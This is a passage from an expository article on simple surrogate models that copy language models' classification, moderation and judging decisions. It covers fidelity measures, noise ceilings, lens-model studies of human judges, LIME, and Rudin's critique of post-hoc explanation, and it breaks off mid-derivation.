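# How much of a language model's judgments simple surrogate models can reproduce

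## What a surrogate is and how its match with a language model is measured

A surrogate model is a small, readable model that copies the decisions of a larger target model. The target may be a language model with billions of parameters, and the surrogate a weighted sum of six features or a list of four if-then rules. To build a surrogate, a researcher runs the target on a set of inputs, records its decisions and fits the small model to those decisions rather than to the correct answers. If the surrogate copies the target well, it serves as a short description that predicts what the target will do.

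The technique predates language models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists a 1995 method for extracting decision trees from neural networks among the early examples, and researchers have since built surrogates of medical risk scores and other statistical models. Language models are a newer target. They now sort documents, remove posts and decide which of two answers is better, often at a scale where no person checks the individual decisions, which makes a readable copy appealing. Researchers can measure what share of these decisions a surrogate reproduces, but they disagree about whether a surrogate that reproduces them also explains the model. Both discussions rely on agreement figures, and a figure such as 93% can describe either a very good copy or a nearly useless one.

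### Three kinds of decision

In classification, the model assigns a text to one of several categories, for instance a complaint to a department or a review to "positive" or "negative". Content moderation is classification under a policy. The outcome is usually keep or remove, and far more posts are kept than removed. In a preference decision, the model picks the better of two answers to a question. A language model that does this is called an LLM judge, and developers use LLM judges to rank other models on public leaderboards.

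The simplest record of a decision is a label, but extracting one from a language model's text takes some care. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, first asked judges to end a free-form explanation with A, B or "tie", and a program could not read a verdict in about 24% of one judge's responses. Ayyagari then required the judges to fill in a form with a fixed verdict field, and these failures almost disappeared.

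A judge can also rate each answer separately, typically from 1 to 10, but its scores can differ from its verdicts in direct comparisons. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times in each format. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept picking winners in direct comparison. A surrogate of the verdicts would therefore copy a different behavior than a surrogate of the scores.

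The third record is a probability. Many language models assign a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can read off the probabilities of "remove" and "keep", or estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers. Researchers often convert the probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at even odds and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Log-odds suit surrogates that add up contributions from separate features, because such a sum can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability.

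How well a surrogate matches a model depends on whether the researcher records the model's labels or its log-odds. Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the label 1. Their log-odds are 0.04 and 4.6. A surrogate of labels only has to predict 1 in both cases, while a surrogate of log-odds has to reproduce the difference between them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) made the stricter comparison, on log-odds, although its targets were clinical prediction models and the language model built the surrogates. The language model's surrogates missed the target's log-odds by 0.126 on average, and an analyst's surrogates missed by 0.186. When the target's probability is 50%, an error of 0.126 moves it to about 53%.

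### The forms a surrogate can take

Vidal and Ferry give the general recipe. From a family of readable models, choose the one that minimizes

L(g, h) + λR(g)

where h is the target, g is the surrogate, L measures how far their outputs differ, and R measures how complicated the surrogate is. The number λ sets the price of complexity. At λ = 0 the best copy wins however unwieldy it is, and as λ rises the surrogate becomes shorter and usually less exact.

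For a sparse linear surrogate, the family consists of weighted sums. Let x₁ to xₖ be the features of an input, such as the length of a post or the number of insults in it. The surrogate's probability that the target decides "remove" is

g(x) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b that minimize

−(1/n) Σᵢ [hᵢ log g(xᵢ) + (1 − hᵢ) log(1 − g(xᵢ))] + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

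Here hᵢ is the target's decision on input i, written as 1 or 0. The first term is the usual logistic regression loss, which is large for confident mistakes. The second term, the sparsity penalty, grows with the absolute size of every weight, so the best solution has many weights at exactly zero, and those features drop out. A researcher can also penalize the number of nonzero weights directly, which gives firmer control over the length of the formula but makes the best solution much harder to find.

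Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted a logistic model of this kind to each of 21 LLM judges. Each judge first compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail, and the model used these comparisons as its features. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the judges' overall choices. Eighty-seven weights are too many for anyone to keep in mind, a problem that a sparsity penalty addresses.

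Rule-based surrogates use conditions instead of weights. A rule list checks its conditions in order, and the first one that holds determines the decision. For example, a list might remove a post if it contains a slur, otherwise remove it if it links to a known scam site, and otherwise keep it. A rule set has no order and removes a post if any of its rules applies. A decision tree starts with one question, and each answer leads to either another question or a decision. Trees and lists can express relationships that a plain weighted sum cannot, such as an insult mattering only when it targets a named person. They are readable only while they are small.

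All of these can be global or local. A global surrogate imitates the target's decisions over a whole set of inputs, such as a month of posts, while a local one imitates them only around a single input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the usual local procedure, known as LIME, which involves making many slightly altered copies of the input, querying the target on each, and fitting the surrogate with the most weight on the copies closest to the original. The resulting surrogate may match the target on that post but not on the next.

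Surrogates also differ in how closely they must match the target. Most are approximate and only have to agree with it on a finite sample, but some are exactly equivalent and give the same output for every possible input. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that compiles a whole ensemble of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical behavior. Exact equivalence is hard to guarantee even for decision trees, because deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. For a language model, whose possible inputs include every text that fits into its window, surrogates are in practice approximate. Vidal and Ferry reserve the word "faithful" for exact equivalence, but it is also used more loosely for a surrogate that matches the target closely, whether or not the two share their reasons.

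### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate. Accuracy is how often a model agrees with reference labels, such as the verdicts of human moderators. A surrogate can have high fidelity but low accuracy if the target itself often disagrees with the reference labels.

Cao and colleagues measured both fidelity and accuracy. Their judges agreed with the reference labels 66.48% of the time on average. The weights that predicted about 82% of the judges' own choices are a surrogate, and the 82% is their fidelity. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted new weights to the reference labels, and average agreement with those labels rose to 71.97%. The new weights are more accurate than the judges, but they are not a surrogate for them, because they were fitted to match the labels even where the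 labels differ from the judges' choices.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it, and Burger shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. He trained a small neural network on an artificial two-dimensional problem, picked 50 points near its decision boundary and fitted a local surrogate around each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighborhood, but 0.1094 in the innermost region, around the point the surrogate was supposed to describe. Only 4.3% of the test points fell into that region, so its larger error had little weight in the overall figure.

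Burger also computed a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the error of a constant reference prediction. The average skill was 0.742 over the neighborhood and 0.258 close to the point. His target was not a language model, but the weighting works the same way for any target. For example, a moderation surrogate tested mostly on harmless posts will get most of its score from them.

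### Four measures, one keyword rule

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same label. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines surrogate fidelity for classification this way. The agreement rate is easy to understand but misleading whenever one outcome dominates.

Cohen's kappa is meant to correct for agreement that occurs by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

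R² applies to scores, probabilities and log-odds. It is 1 minus the ratio of two sums, the squared differences between the surrogate's and target's outputs over the squared differences between the target's outputs and their mean. This is the share of the target's variation that the surrogate captures. It can fall below zero, which means the surrogate matches the target less closely than a constant equal to the target's mean would. In *When stakes are high* (2020), one type of linear surrogate captured 90% of the variance of a gradient boosting machine (a large ensemble of trees) on average over six datasets.

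The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the surrogate ranks posts. It is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post that the target removed than to a randomly chosen post that the target kept, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Suppose a language model reviews 1,000 posts and removes 100. A surrogate that removes nothing agrees with the model on the other 900, so its agreement rate is 90%, although it contains no information about what kinds of posts the model removes. A second surrogate removes every post that contains a word from a certain list. It removes 60 of the 100 posts that the model removed and 30 that the model kept. It therefore agrees with the model on 60 removals and 870 kept posts, for an agreement rate of 93%.

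To compute kappa, we need the agreement expected by chance. The model removes 10% of posts and the rule removes 9%, so by chance both would remove 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% of posts and both would keep 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9%, for a total agreement of 82.8%. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.59. We can compute the other two measures from the same counts by treating "remove" as 1 and "keep" as 0.

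| Measure | Remove nothing | Keyword rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| R² | −0.11 | 0.22 |

Every row describes the same keyword rule, but it looks like an excellent copy of the model if judged by its 93% agreement rate and a poor one if judged by its kappa of 0.22. If the model and the surrogate had each removed 500 of the 1,000 posts, a 93% agreement rate would have meant a kappa of 0.86.

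These measures therefore can't be converted into one another, and they can rank two cases in opposite order. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators labeled 100 items and agreed on 89% of pairwise comparisons. But one label was so common that a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Yagubyan's two judges agreed less often, in 76% of cases, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51.

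AUC and R² take different inputs from the other two measures. AUC ignores the threshold at which a score turns into a decision. A surrogate may rank all posts perfectly, with an AUC of 1, and still remove none of them because its threshold is too high. R² depends on the size of every error, so it penalizes a surrogate that ranks posts correctly but exaggerates their probabilities, while AUC does not. Researchers must decide separately what level of fidelity is high enough. *Petal-X* (2024), which presents a tool for explaining cardiovascular risk, measured fidelity by rank correlation and used the existing printed-style score charts as the standard for adequacy.

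### The ceiling that the model's own wavering sets

A language model often gives different answers to the same question, although we have so far treated the target's decision as fixed. Some of this variation is deliberate, since developers allow some randomness in how words are selected, controlled by a setting called temperature. But some variation remains even when the temperature is set to zero.

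A surrogate that always returns the same output for the same input cannot match every run of a model whose answers vary. Suppose that on some input the model gives its usual answer with probability p and its only other answer with probability 1 − p. Two separate runs then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A fixed surrogate does best by always giving the usual answer, which matches a new run with probability p. For p = 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time, while the surrogate can match a run 90% of the time.

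The ceiling is thus higher than the model's agreement with itself, because a comparison of two runs contains two sources of noise and a comparison of a run with a fixed surrogate contains only one. Something similar holds for people. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue that a system can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with one another, contrary to a common belief. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) contains a real case, in which three experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations and with a language model on 95.7%.

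Studies of LLM judges measure how much judgments vary between runs in different ways, which affects what ceiling can be inferred. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero and calculated the share of pairs of runs that differed. This ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges and benchmarks. For his main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 4.9% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, so two runs agreed about 95% of the time. If two runs agree at an average rate a, the ceiling must lie between a and (1 + a)/2, which here is between about 95% and 97.5%.

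Yagubyan instead counted the share of runs outside the majority verdict, which is 1 − p. His average was 13.6% at temperature 1, which gives a ceiling of about 86%. However, he deliberately used answer pairs of similar quality and shuffled which answer came first. Some of the variation is therefore a response to the order, which a surrogate that had access to the order could in principle predict. Earlier test-retest studies, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes, found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

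A model's answers hardly vary on most inputs, so the averages mostly reflect instability on close calls. Ayyagari's main judge gave conflicting verdicts in roughly 40% of run pairs on the items where its verdict ever changed. Changes of wording seem to have a similar effect. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's incomes under 50 variants of a prompt, and its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the point where they switch. A test set full of borderline cases will therefore have a lower ceiling on how well a surrogate can match the model than a random sample will.

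To get around this problem, a surrogate can copy the majority verdict of many runs instead of the verdict of a single run. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs was enough on average to recover the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. This raises the ceiling toward 100% but takes eleven times as many runs. The surrogate also then describes the model's usual decision, which may differ from the one a particular user receives.

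Noise in the measurements of a model's judgments limits how closely a surrogate can match them. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of how much individual problems gain from further training, uses a result that also applies to surrogates. If R is the reliability of the averaged measurements, meaning the share of their variance that would recur in new runs, no predictor can be expected to correlate with them above √R. A predictor with correlation ρ captures ρ²/R of the variance that any predictor could explain. With a reliability of 0.81, for example, a correlation of 0.6 captures 44% of the explainable variance and 36% of the total.

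### The share of the reachable gap

A baseline and a ceiling together give a raw fidelity figure some meaning. The share of the reachable gap that a surrogate closes is

(fidelity − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If a surrogate matches 82% of an LLM judge's choices between two answers, a coin toss would match 50%, and the judge's inconsistency limits the possible match to 92%, then the surrogate closes (82 − 50) / (92 − 50) = 32/42, or about 76%, of the gap between chance and the ceiling. Kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline and 100% as the ceiling. Burger's skill score also has this form, with a perfect copy as the ceiling.

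*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes the same correction for probes, small models that predict a quantity from a network's internal activations. In one experiment, changing the data lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40, but it also lowered the highest achievable R² from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the available range that the probe achieved rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82.

The correction is accurate only if both of its reference points are. Garg warns that underestimating the ceiling inflates the share of the gap closed, and this mistake is easy to make with language models. If the judge in the example gives its usual answer 92% of the time on every input, two of its runs agree only about 85% of the time. A researcher who uses 85% as the ceiling instead of 92% will report that the surrogate closes 91% of the gap instead of 76%.

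The baseline is also a choice. A coin toss is easy to beat. If the rule "pick the longer answer" already matched 65% of the judge's choices, using it as the baseline would lower the share to 17/27, or 63%. In the moderation example, the obvious baseline is to remove nothing, which gives 90% agreement. With a ceiling of 97%, the keyword rule closes (93 − 90) / (97 − 90), or 43%, of the gap, so its 93% agreement is the weaker of the two results.

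## The view that a model which predicts the decisions explains them

A surrogate that closes most of the gap between baseline and ceiling predicts what the target will decide on new inputs. Some researchers hold that it also explains the decisions, because it shows which features of an input affect them, in which direction and how strongly. On this view, users want to know how the decisions depend on the inputs, so a formula that captures this dependence on new cases explains the decisions even if the target does not compute that formula. Psychologists developed this idea in studies of human experts decades before anyone applied it to a language model.

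### Modeling the human judge

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice President of the United States, suggested using linear models to find out what corn judges considered. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits him with anticipating the field by 32 years. The field's theory came from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who asked in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956) how perception gives people a stable grasp of the things that matter to them. In his lens model, a judge cannot observe the fact in question, such as whether a patient is psychotic, and relies on cues, such as test scores. The cues stand between the fact and the judgment like a lens. The judge does well if each cue's relation to the judgment matches its relation to the fact.

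Policy capturing fits a regression to the judge's side of the lens model. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes the procedure. A clinician rates a series of patients from the same set of numerical cues, and the researcher regresses the ratings on the cues. The resulting weights are the clinician's "policy", a linear surrogate for the clinician. Goldberg reports that ten years of such studies had shown that, for many kinds of clinical decision, a weighted sum of the cues predicts a judge at about the level of the judge's own reliability. This is close to the highest correlation any predictor could reach. If a clinician's two ratings of the same patients correlate at 0.80, that maximum is √0.80, or 0.89, and a surrogate that correlates with the ratings at 0.80 captures 0.64/0.80, or 80%, of the explainable variance.

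The lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd published in 1964 and Tucker reformulated the same year, connects this surrogate to the judge's accuracy:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the facts.
- R_e is the correlation between the facts and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
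- G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of these two weighted sums.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two weighted sums.

The equation comes from splitting both the facts and the judgments into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. Regression remainders don't correlate with the cues, so only the product of the two predicted parts and the product of the two remainders are left. In surrogate terms, r_a is the target's accuracy, R_s is the surrogate's fidelity (measured as a correlation on the cases used for fitting), and G·R_e is the surrogate's own accuracy. C indicates whether the surrogate leaves out something valid. It rises above zero if a clinician picks up a real sign of illness that is not among the cues, or combines the cues in a useful way that a sum cannot express.

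Goldberg applied the equation to 29 clinical psychologists who had used 11 scores from a personality test to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than the separate scores, so a weighted sum should have been a poor substitute for their judgment. For the average clinician, R_s was 0.77, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46 and C was 0.08. The first term of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second is about 0.05. Their sum, about 0.29, is close to the clinicians' measured accuracy of 0.28. The surrogate's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31.

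The surrogates were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to, and this held for 25 of the 29 clinicians. When Goldberg fitted the surrogates to a tenth of the patients and compared both on the rest, the surrogate was still more accurate 72% of the time. He attributed this to boredom, fatigue and distraction, which make people apply their own policy unevenly, while the surrogate applies it the same way every time. The data fit this explanation, since averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removes much of the noise, and a surrogate of that average was no more accurate than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35).

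A surrogate that predicts the facts more accurately than the judge it models has not necessarily found that judge's particular weights, since many other weights would have done as well, for reasons that Dawes and Corrigan set out in 1974. Holders of the view can take the surrogate's greater accuracy as a sign that the regression separates the judge's policy from the noise around it. Dawes tested that reading by replacing the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only their signs. In five data sets, the random weights predicted the facts about as accurately as the judges' surrogates did, and equal weights did better than the surrogates in all five. These comparisons do not test whether equal weights would also have predicted each judge's own ratings, which is what matters for fidelity.

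The psychologists were careful about the word "explain". Goldberg saw little controversy about the power of such models to predict, but he called using them to explain how clinicians combine cues "probably somewhat inappropriate". Dawes granted that understanding is not the same as prediction, but added that few people would accept an understanding that brought no ability to predict.

Linear surrogates fit many kinds of judges besides clinicians. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments (the 2008 journal version counts 249 tasks). Mean R_s was 0.80. The judges' mean accuracy was 0.55, while their surrogates would have reached 0.64. Mean C was only 0.05, so the part of the judgments that the surrogates missed contained little valid information on average. C was higher, at 0.13, where judges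 had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.17 where they were experts, which suggests that these judges used information the researchers had not recorded. These averages are approximate. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) faults earlier meta-analyses for failing to correct properly for measurement error and other artifacts of study design.

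Language models may suit the method better than people do. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that language models often label texts more consistently than human annotators. With less noise to remove, a surrogate is less likely to outperform the model it imitates, but it can match that model's judgments more closely.

### LIME and MUSE

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) brought the approach to machine learning with LIME, the local procedure mentioned in the previous section. It defines explaining a prediction as giving a person a qualitative understanding of how the parts of the input relate to the prediction. This is the modern form of the view, since the definition does not refer to the model's internal workings. However, an explanation must be "locally faithful", meaning that it must match the model's behavior near the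 input being explained.

Suppose a language model has removed a post of ten different words. LIME represents the post as ten ones, one for each word, whatever representation the model itself uses. It makes altered copies by deleting a random number of words, chosen at random, and records each copy as a row of ones and zeros. It then runs the model on every copy and notes the probability of removal. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 copies as a typical number. Explaining a decision by a forest of 1,000 decision trees with that many copies took them less than three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one decision by a language model takes 5,000 calls to the model.

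LIME then weights each copy by its closeness to the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original post, z is the copy, D is the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, D can be the cosine distance, which is 0.05 for a copy that keeps nine of the ten words and 0.29 for one that keeps five. With σ = 0.25, their weights are 0.96 and 0.25.

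In the last step LIME fits a sparse linear surrogate g by minimizing

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the model's probability for the copy and z′ is the row of ones and zeros. The surrogate may use at most K words. LIME selects them with a sparsity penalty and then sets their weights by least squares. The user receives a short list of words, each with a number for how strongly it pushed this one post toward removal or away from it.

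Ribeiro and colleagues' best example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of new messages, which would normally be a reason to trust it. LIME's surrogate model showed that in one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The surrogate made it possible to find a fault in the data that was not apparent from the accuracy figure, without examining the classifier's internals.

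"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier, which introduced LIME, also describes where the method fails. A surrogate built on the presence or absence of parts of an image cannot represent the fact that a model calls all sepia-toned images "retro", and a linear surrogate will be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. The paper proposes reporting the surrogate's error to warn readers, but it would calculate that error on the same altered copies of the input used to fit the surrogate, so a strict test needs fresh copies.

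MUSE, which Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a global, rule-based counterpart. Its outer conditions divide the inputs into groups, such as replies and original posts, and a few if-then rules within each group describe what the target decides. The fitting procedure rewards agreement with the target and penalizes long or overlapping rules. Users can choose the features that define the groups, so a moderator who cares about replies can ask for a description organized around them.

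### The case for counting prediction as explanation

The central argument is that a surrogate can fail a test of prediction on held-out inputs. An account composed after a decision can always be made to fit it, but a surrogate produces its answer before the target does. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, show that surrogates do not pass this test automatically. They had five language models judge credit applicants on 20 cues, such as loan duration, savings and employment, and fitted a logistic regression to each model's decisions on 600 cases. In cross-validation the AUC lay between 0.907 and 0.944. The same method, cues and cases gave only 0.776 for the historical credit decisions in the data set. One likely reason is that the language models had only the listed cues, while the original decisions may have been based on other information as well.

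The method also needs no access to the target's internals, so a researcher can apply it to any model that answers queries and compare the results across models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) fits a logistic regression to a language model's choice probabilities between options with five attributes, and treats the coefficients as the model's preferences. Working without internal access is less of an advantage for language models than it was for clinicians. As Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, researchers can only infer how people use cues, but they can record and replace a language model's internal states. In his experiments with open-weight models, those states often contained information about a text's authorship that the models' answers did not use. A defender of surrogates can reply that users encounter the answers rather than the internal states,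 and that outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a closed model.

A third, practical argument is that someone who knows the weights can foresee decisions and object to the policy behind them. In Weller and Barkett's credit study, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68%, yet both were right about half the time, so their accuracy didn't reveal how different their policies were. The weights also showed that the historical decisions relied on the applicant's sex and marital status about as much as on housing or property, and that the language models on average relied on those traits less. A regulator can object to a weight of that kind but can say little about a model's billions of parameters.

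Explicit weights can also help change a policy. In a second study, Weller and Barkett fitted weights to decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and described them to language models as strong, moderate or weak indicators. The similarity between GPT-5.4-nano's weights and the court's rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, on a scale from −1 to 1. Describing the weights this way had little effect in the credit study, where no model's similarity exceeded 0.21.

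### Superficialism about belief

In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends entirely on "superficial" facts, meaning how they are disposed to act, feel and reason, and not on how their brain stores information. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to enjoy parties, talk a lot and seek out company, whatever mechanism reliably produces this pattern. If priorities work the same way, a language model that consistently favors safety over brevity has that priority regardless of its internal mechanism, and a surrogate that captures the pattern has captured the priority itself. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) applies this idea to language models' choices.

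Critics such as the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum object that such explanations are nearly circular. It seems to add very little to say that someone enjoyed a party because she is an extravert, and extraverts enjoy parties. In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2020) answers with an example from astronomy. Before Newton, some astronomers wrongly attributed the path of Mars to crystalline spheres, and others to magnetic chains or vortices. He says the equations that predicted where Mars would appear were "explanation enough for now". He accepts that a correct account of the mechanism would be better, but thinks a premature one is worse than none. How well this argument defends surrogate models depends on how much researchers know about the mechanism, and they can learn more about how a language model works than Renaissance astronomers could about what moved the planets.

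Schwitzgebel's theory also requires conscious experience for belief. He therefore defines a substitute for machines, "belief*", which rests on behavior and on internal states that can be characterized through behavior. A language model has a belief* in a claim if it consistently asserts the claim when asked, uses it where relevant, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and keeps to it unless there is new evidence. In March 2025 he found that language models met this standard for facts such as the capital of France. They did not meet it for whether waffles are better than eggs, a question ChatGPT 4.5 answered differently on different occasions.

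This standard is stricter than a high fidelity score, because Schwitzgebel requires the pattern to hold robustly across a wide variety of situations, and a fidelity score covers only those in the test set. The keyword rule in the earlier moderation example matched the model's decisions on 93% of posts, but that does not show that the model has a policy against those words. To have such a policy, the model would also have to remove posts containing the words when the posts come from a different forum or the surrounding text is new.

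## The view that matching decisions is not explaining them

Critics of the predictive view accept that a surrogate can predict a language model's decisions but deny that this shows why the model makes them. The psychologist Paul Hoffman drew the same distinction in 1960 when he called linear models of human judges "paramorphic". Dawes explains the term as meaning that a weighted average can simulate a judge whose mind does not compute one.

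### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate misdescribes the model wherever their outputs differ, and that if they never differ, the surrogate can replace the model. Any readable surrogate for a model that is too complex to read must therefore be wrong on some inputs. Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, and she concludes that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong can trust neither the surrogate nor the model.

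Defenders of surrogates can answer that many of these errors are easy to find. Once the model has decided a case, anyone can compare the surrogate's output with the model's and discard the surrogate for that case if they differ. For new cases, fidelity on held-out inputs shows how often to expect a mistake. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) treats fidelity and simplicity as conflicting goals, but argues that describing a model in one region takes a less complex surrogate than describing it everywhere. Even a perfect copy can be simpler than the original, as Vidal and Ferry's single-tree copies of ensembles show, although surrogates of language models are not perfect copies.

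Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate may match a model almost perfectly while using entirely different features, a problem that higher fidelity does not fix. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had weight even with age and criminal history included, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, race may have received weight in the linear model only because it compensated for a curve that such a model cannot represent. Rudin argues that the surrogate cannot settle whether COMPAS uses race, and she proposes calling surrogates like this one "summaries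 of predictions".

People who defend surrogate models can agree to call them summaries rather than explanations and still use them, because a summary that correctly predicts who will get a high score is useful to anyone who has to plan around the scores. But correct predictions aren't enough to show a defendant whether race itself raised his score.

### Readable models from the start

Rudin proposes using models that people can read, instead of black boxes, for high-stakes decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted arrests within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. People can read the list itself, so it needs no surrogate. Rudin suggests that governments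 could forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists.

She expects such models to exist in many fields, because many different models often achieve nearly the same accuracy on the same data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the Rashomon set as the models that perform about as well as the best ones in their class. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

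This argument is weaker for language. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects simple models to do well on noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, two people with the same age and criminal record may differ in whether they reoffend. She counts language and image recognition among the problems without such noise, where very complex networks dominate. Moderation and preference judgments probably fall in between, since people often disagree about which post breaks a policy or which answer is better. But the input is still text rather than a table with columns for age and prior offenses, so someone has to extract features first, and a rule list can use only those features.

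Supporters of the remedy answer that developers can build readable steps into a network. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are the computation itself, not a later reconstruction of it. Such classifiers were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that even deep networks for vision have equally accurate readable versions. Still, identifying bird species is a much narrower task than judging any text under any policy.

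A model designed to be readable may also explain less than it appears to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Some researchers regarded attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each word, as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on that view.

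Rudin has since coauthored a more permissive proposal, *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The method finds the smallest number of features that would reverse a decision if they were set to typical values. If a bank's model rejects an applicant only because she has no credit history, that number is one, however many features the model uses. The method runs the model itself on the changed inputs, so it does not depend on a surrogate's fidelity. The numbers were low for most common kinds of model. However, the method is meant mainly for tables of meaningful features, and it is unclear what the typical value of a word in a post would be.

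### Why weighted sums fit almost any rule

Even excellent fidelity may reveal little about the rule behind the decisions, because weighted sums closely fit many rules that involve no addition. Building on Dawes (1972), Dawes and Corrigan explained in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1974) why this happens when cues are conditionally monotone, meaning that more of a cue favors the same answer whatever the other cues are. For example, a patient with a higher score on a schizophrenia scale is more likely to be psychotic whatever her other scores. Researchers tend to choose such cues or can rescale them to fit. In computer simulations, Dawes and a colleague found that sums approximated various nonlinear rules with conditionally monotone cues very well.

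Measurement error improves the fit further. Suppose a committee admits only students whose grades and test scores both exceed a cutoff. On a graph of grades against test scores, the boundary of the admitted group is a right angle, which no weighted sum can reproduce. But if the recorded grades and scores contain errors, the best boundary for predicting admission is a curve, and with enough error it approaches a straight line. Random errors in the decisions themselves also do little harm, because on average they shrink all the weights by the same factor.

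A small example shows how good the fit can be. Suppose a model scores posts by multiplying two features, x₁ and x₂, perhaps the severity of an insult and the prominence of its target. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so each has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. We can rewrite the product as

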